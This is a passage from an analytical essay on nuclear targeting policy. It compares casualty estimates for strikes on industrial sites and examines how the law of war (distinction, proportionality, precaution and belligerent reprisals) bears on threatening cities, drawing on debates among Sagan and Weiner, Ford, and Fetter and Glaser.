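| 3 kilotons | 47,000 | 67,000 |
| 10 kilotons | 62,000 | 187,000 |
| 30 kilotons | 110,000 | 537,000 |
| 100 kilotons | 249,000 | 1.2 million |
| 300 kilotons | 659,000 | 2.0 million |

At 100 kilotons, about the yield of the most common American warhead at the time, each weapon kills or injures about 100,000 people. In the 2001 study of attacks on Russian cities, the figure for warheads from silos was over 330,000. This rough comparison suggests that choosing isolated plants reduces casualties a good deal and that using smaller weapons reduces them even more. Casualties also vary from plant to plant. A 100-kiloton weapon on a power station near Yekaterinburg kills or injures about as many people as a 10-kiloton weapon on the steelworks at Nizhny Tagil.

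These totals leave out people who would die later because they had no heating, clean water or sewage treatment, so a country that lost hundreds of power stations could suffer far more than the table shows. For this reason Kristensen and colleagues would strike only power stations that supply military industry.

A more serious problem with the proposal is that its weapons might not survive a first strike. By 2025 it would have retired every missile submarine and left about 500 warheads, mostly on 200 missiles in silos and on bombers that would normally carry no nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues thought submarines looked too much like first-strike weapons. But silos and bomber bases are the easiest targets for a first strike, and a state that relies only on retaliation needs weapons that can survive one. The plan makes sense only if other countries also give up most of their ability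 to strike first, as its designers hoped they would.

An article in Small Wars Journal suggests choosing civilian targets in China by the value of property instead of by population. It argues that real estate is a better guide to what the Chinese elite would lose, and that threats based on it could be more proportionate and believable. But expensive property tends to be in crowded cities, so planners using this method could still end up targeting the centre of Shanghai.

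### What the law of war requires

International law limits nuclear targeting through treaties, which bind the states that join them, and through *customary law*, which binds nearly every state. Customary law develops from what states do because they believe the law requires it. The main treaty on targeting is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined it, but in 1987 it accepted three of the treaty's principles as customary law, and since 2013 it has said without qualification that they apply to its nuclear plans. In *The Rule of Law and the Role of Strategy in U.S. Nuclear Doctrine* (2021), the political scientist Sagan and the lawyer Weiner explain what these principles would mean in a nuclear war.

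*Distinction* forbids attacks aimed at civilians or civilian property. A political leader who commands the armed forces is a lawful target, but most other politicians are not. Sagan and Weiner conclude that after a North Korean nuclear attack, the United States could lawfully try to kill Kim Jong-un, but not the country's whole leadership. The same reasoning would probably rule out some of the targets Payne's group wants to threaten in Moscow.

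*Proportionality* forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It does not mean matching the damage the enemy did. Sagan and Weiner count protecting one's own civilians from further attack as a military advantage, so whether a strike is proportionate depends on whether it would prevent such attacks.

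Suppose a strike on enemy missiles would kill 500,000 foreign civilians and had a 90 percent chance of preventing an attack that would kill 3 million people at home. The strike would save 2.7 million lives at home on average and might be lawful, though the law sets no exact ratio of lives lost to lives saved. If the enemy had enough hidden missiles to kill the same 3 million people anyway, the strike would save almost nobody and would be very hard to justify.

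Sagan and Weiner compare two cases of this kind. In one, North Korea destroys San Francisco and kills 300,000 people. American strikes on North Korea's remaining missiles could be proportionate because they might destroy most of them. In the other, Russia invades Estonia and uses one nuclear weapon on a NATO air base. A large attack on Russian nuclear forces would be unlawful because Russia could still retaliate, but the United States could lawfully reply with a limited strike meant to deter further attacks.

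*Precaution* requires an attacker to take every feasible step to reduce harm to civilians. If a conventional weapon would work, the attacker has to use it. Otherwise, it should use the smallest nuclear weapon that would work. This duty becomes more demanding as technology improves. Half of the 600-kiloton warheads on the first American submarine missiles would have landed more than 1.1 miles from their targets, while half of today's B61-12 bombs should land within 100 feet. The B61-12 can also reportedly be set to explode with as little as 2 percent of the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

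American planners have not always been so sparing with nuclear weapons. According to the analyst Ankit Panda, whom Sagan and Weiner cite, they assigned twenty submarine warheads to North Korea's long-range missile sites in 2017, although some planners thought conventional weapons could probably destroy all but one of the sites.

Intention also affects whether an attack is lawful. A state cannot lawfully strike a barracks in order to kill the families living nearby. Sagan and Weiner argue that once strategists rely on "collateral damage" to deter an enemy, the damage is no longer collateral and the strategy is illegal. If they are right, the United States cannot lawfully rely on the deaths that Lieber and Press say its policy would cause to deter enemies. Attacks on infrastructure could also be unlawful if their real purpose was to make civilians suffer.

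The law therefore gives Payne's group less support than they suggest. It forbids deliberate attacks on cities, but on Sagan and Weiner's reading it also forbids an all-out strike on Russia's nuclear forces.

### Can a state answer in kind?

Lieber and Press suggest several legal defences for threatening cities. One is *belligerent reprisal*, an otherwise unlawful act of war that a state claims is lawful because it answers the enemy's violation. The Lieber Institute's *Reprisals with Weapons* lists strict conditions. The enemy must already have committed serious violations, and the state must announce the reprisal and use it only as a last resort to make the enemy obey the law. The reprisal must be proportionate to the original violation and may never target wounded soldiers, prisoners of war or civilians under occupation.

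The hybrid strategy fits these conditions badly. Firing a hundred weapons to punish Russia for destroying American cities would not be a lawful reprisal, because punishment is not a permitted purpose. Striking one city to stop Russia from destroying more would come closer to being lawful. As Lewis argued, a president could rarely be sure that an attack was over, so lawyers might nearly always be able to say that a strike was meant to stop it.

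Additional Protocol I bans all reprisals against civilians. The United States objected in 1987 that the ban would remove a threat that protected civilians on both sides. In 1995 it repeated that the ban was not customary law. Sagan and Weiner argue that it has since become customary law. When Iran and Iraq bombed each other's cities in the 1980s and called it retaliation, the UN Security Council condemned the attacks. In 2000 an international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that customary law forbade reprisals against civilians.

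A state can escape a new customary rule if it objects consistently while the rule is forming. Sagan and Weiner think the United States has not objected enough since 1995 to qualify. The US promise in 2013 not to target civilians made no exception for reprisals. In *The Illegality of Targeting Civilians by Way of Belligerent Reprisal*, Weiner (2021) urged the US government to openly accept the ban on such reprisals.

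Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, disagreed in one of two letters published as Ford, Harvey and colleagues (2021), *Are Belligerent Reprisals against Civilians Legal?*, and summarised his case on his website, the New Paradigms Forum. He argued that some of the statements Sagan and Weiner had used to show a change of mind came before the government had explained its objections, so they could not have withdrawn those objections. US Army legal handbooks have described the traditional right of reprisal in every edition available online since 2001. Ford also thought the 2013 promise proved nothing, because the United States had promised to obey the law without specifying what the law on reprisals was.

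Ford makes the stronger argument about the 2013 promise, because a general rule against targeting civilians is compatible with an unstated exception. However, army handbooks are a less visible way to object than the public statements in which other governments have condemned reprisals. In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross found that most states had renounced reprisals against civilians, but it did not go as far as calling the ban customary law. Moir, in *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law*, calls reprisals "largely discredited" but still treats the status of the ban as an open question. Governments that want to keep the option still have a respectable legal argument for it, though that argument would not permit revenge.

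### Would obeying the law make war more likely?

Fetter and Glaser (2022), in *Legal, but Lethal*, accept most of Sagan and Weiner's account of the law but think the United States should not follow it. The law of war is meant to limit suffering once a war has begun, whereas nuclear strategy is mainly meant to prevent one. They would choose the safest strategy even if the law ruled it out.

Fetter and Glaser worry most that a ban on attacking cities helps people who want more weapons for attacking missiles. A careful lawyer might conclude that the law also forbids a disarming strike on Russia, but they expect officials to ignore that conclusion. They think large counterforce arsenals encourage both sides to fire early in a crisis. They prefer a range of strikes on civilian targets, starting with isolated industrial sites, with little or no counterforce against major powers. This goes further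 than the hybrid strategy, which would keep American counterforce weapons.

Fetter and Glaser also think that an enemy could find the limits of a lawful policy by testing it. It might destroy an isolated American refinery. If the United States hit only a military base in reply, the enemy could attack something larger, and would eventually learn that the United States would never retaliate against its cities. The enemy would be taking an enormous risk at each step, since an angry president could abandon the policy and attack those cities.

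Sagan and Weiner emphasize that risk. They argue that no enemy could be certain an American president would obey the law after losing a city, and that enemies are more likely to believe a smaller, lawful threat. In the earlier notation, such a threat has a lower *D* but a higher π. They also note that in 2010 the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against most non-nuclear states, even after a chemical or biological attack, and they saw no increase in chemical or biological threats over the next decade. That is mildly reassuring, but we can infer little about how Russia would behave from a promise to countries without nuclear weapons.

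The law could also affect whether anyone carried out the threat. In 2017 General John Hyten, who then commanded American nuclear forces, said he would tell the president if an order was illegal and offer lawful alternatives. An enemy might therefore doubt that officers would obey an order to destroy a city. But officials may not consider the law when they choose a target. In the 2016 war game about a Russian strike in the Baltics, neither group of American officials raised any legal issues, according to Sagan and Weiner, even when one group chose to bomb Belarus.

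Lieber and Press suggest that, to prevent a war, a government could lawfully plan an attack on cities even if carrying it out would be illegal. They compare this with NATO's plans to hand American nuclear weapons to non-nuclear allies in wartime, which would break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if carried out. But Additional Protocol I bans threats as well as acts if their main purpose is to terrorise civilians. A government could reply that it wanted to frighten the enemy's leaders, though this is much less plausible if those leaders don't care about their people.

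The moral disagreement is partly about whether results can justify threatening cities. Fetter and Glaser say the most ethical policy is the one that best prevents nuclear war and stops it from escalating, and Acton would minimise expected deaths from both nuclear and conventional war. Sagan and Weiner believe that civilians keep their rights even when their government commits crimes. They note that North Vietnam tortured American prisoners, but few people thought this entitled the United States to torture North Vietnamese prisoners. A child in Moscow would be no more responsible for an attack on Chicago than a captured North Vietnamese conscript was for the torture of Americans.

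People who judge the threat by its results have to compare it with what would happen without it. If attacking cities would kill three times as many people as the present plans would, threatening to attack them has to cut the chance of war by more than two-thirds to save lives on average. Nobody in this debate has evidence of an effect that large. Lieber and Press don't need the effect to be that large, because they think the present plans would kill about as many people anyway. Their case is therefore much weaker if a president would hold back from attacking military targets in cities.
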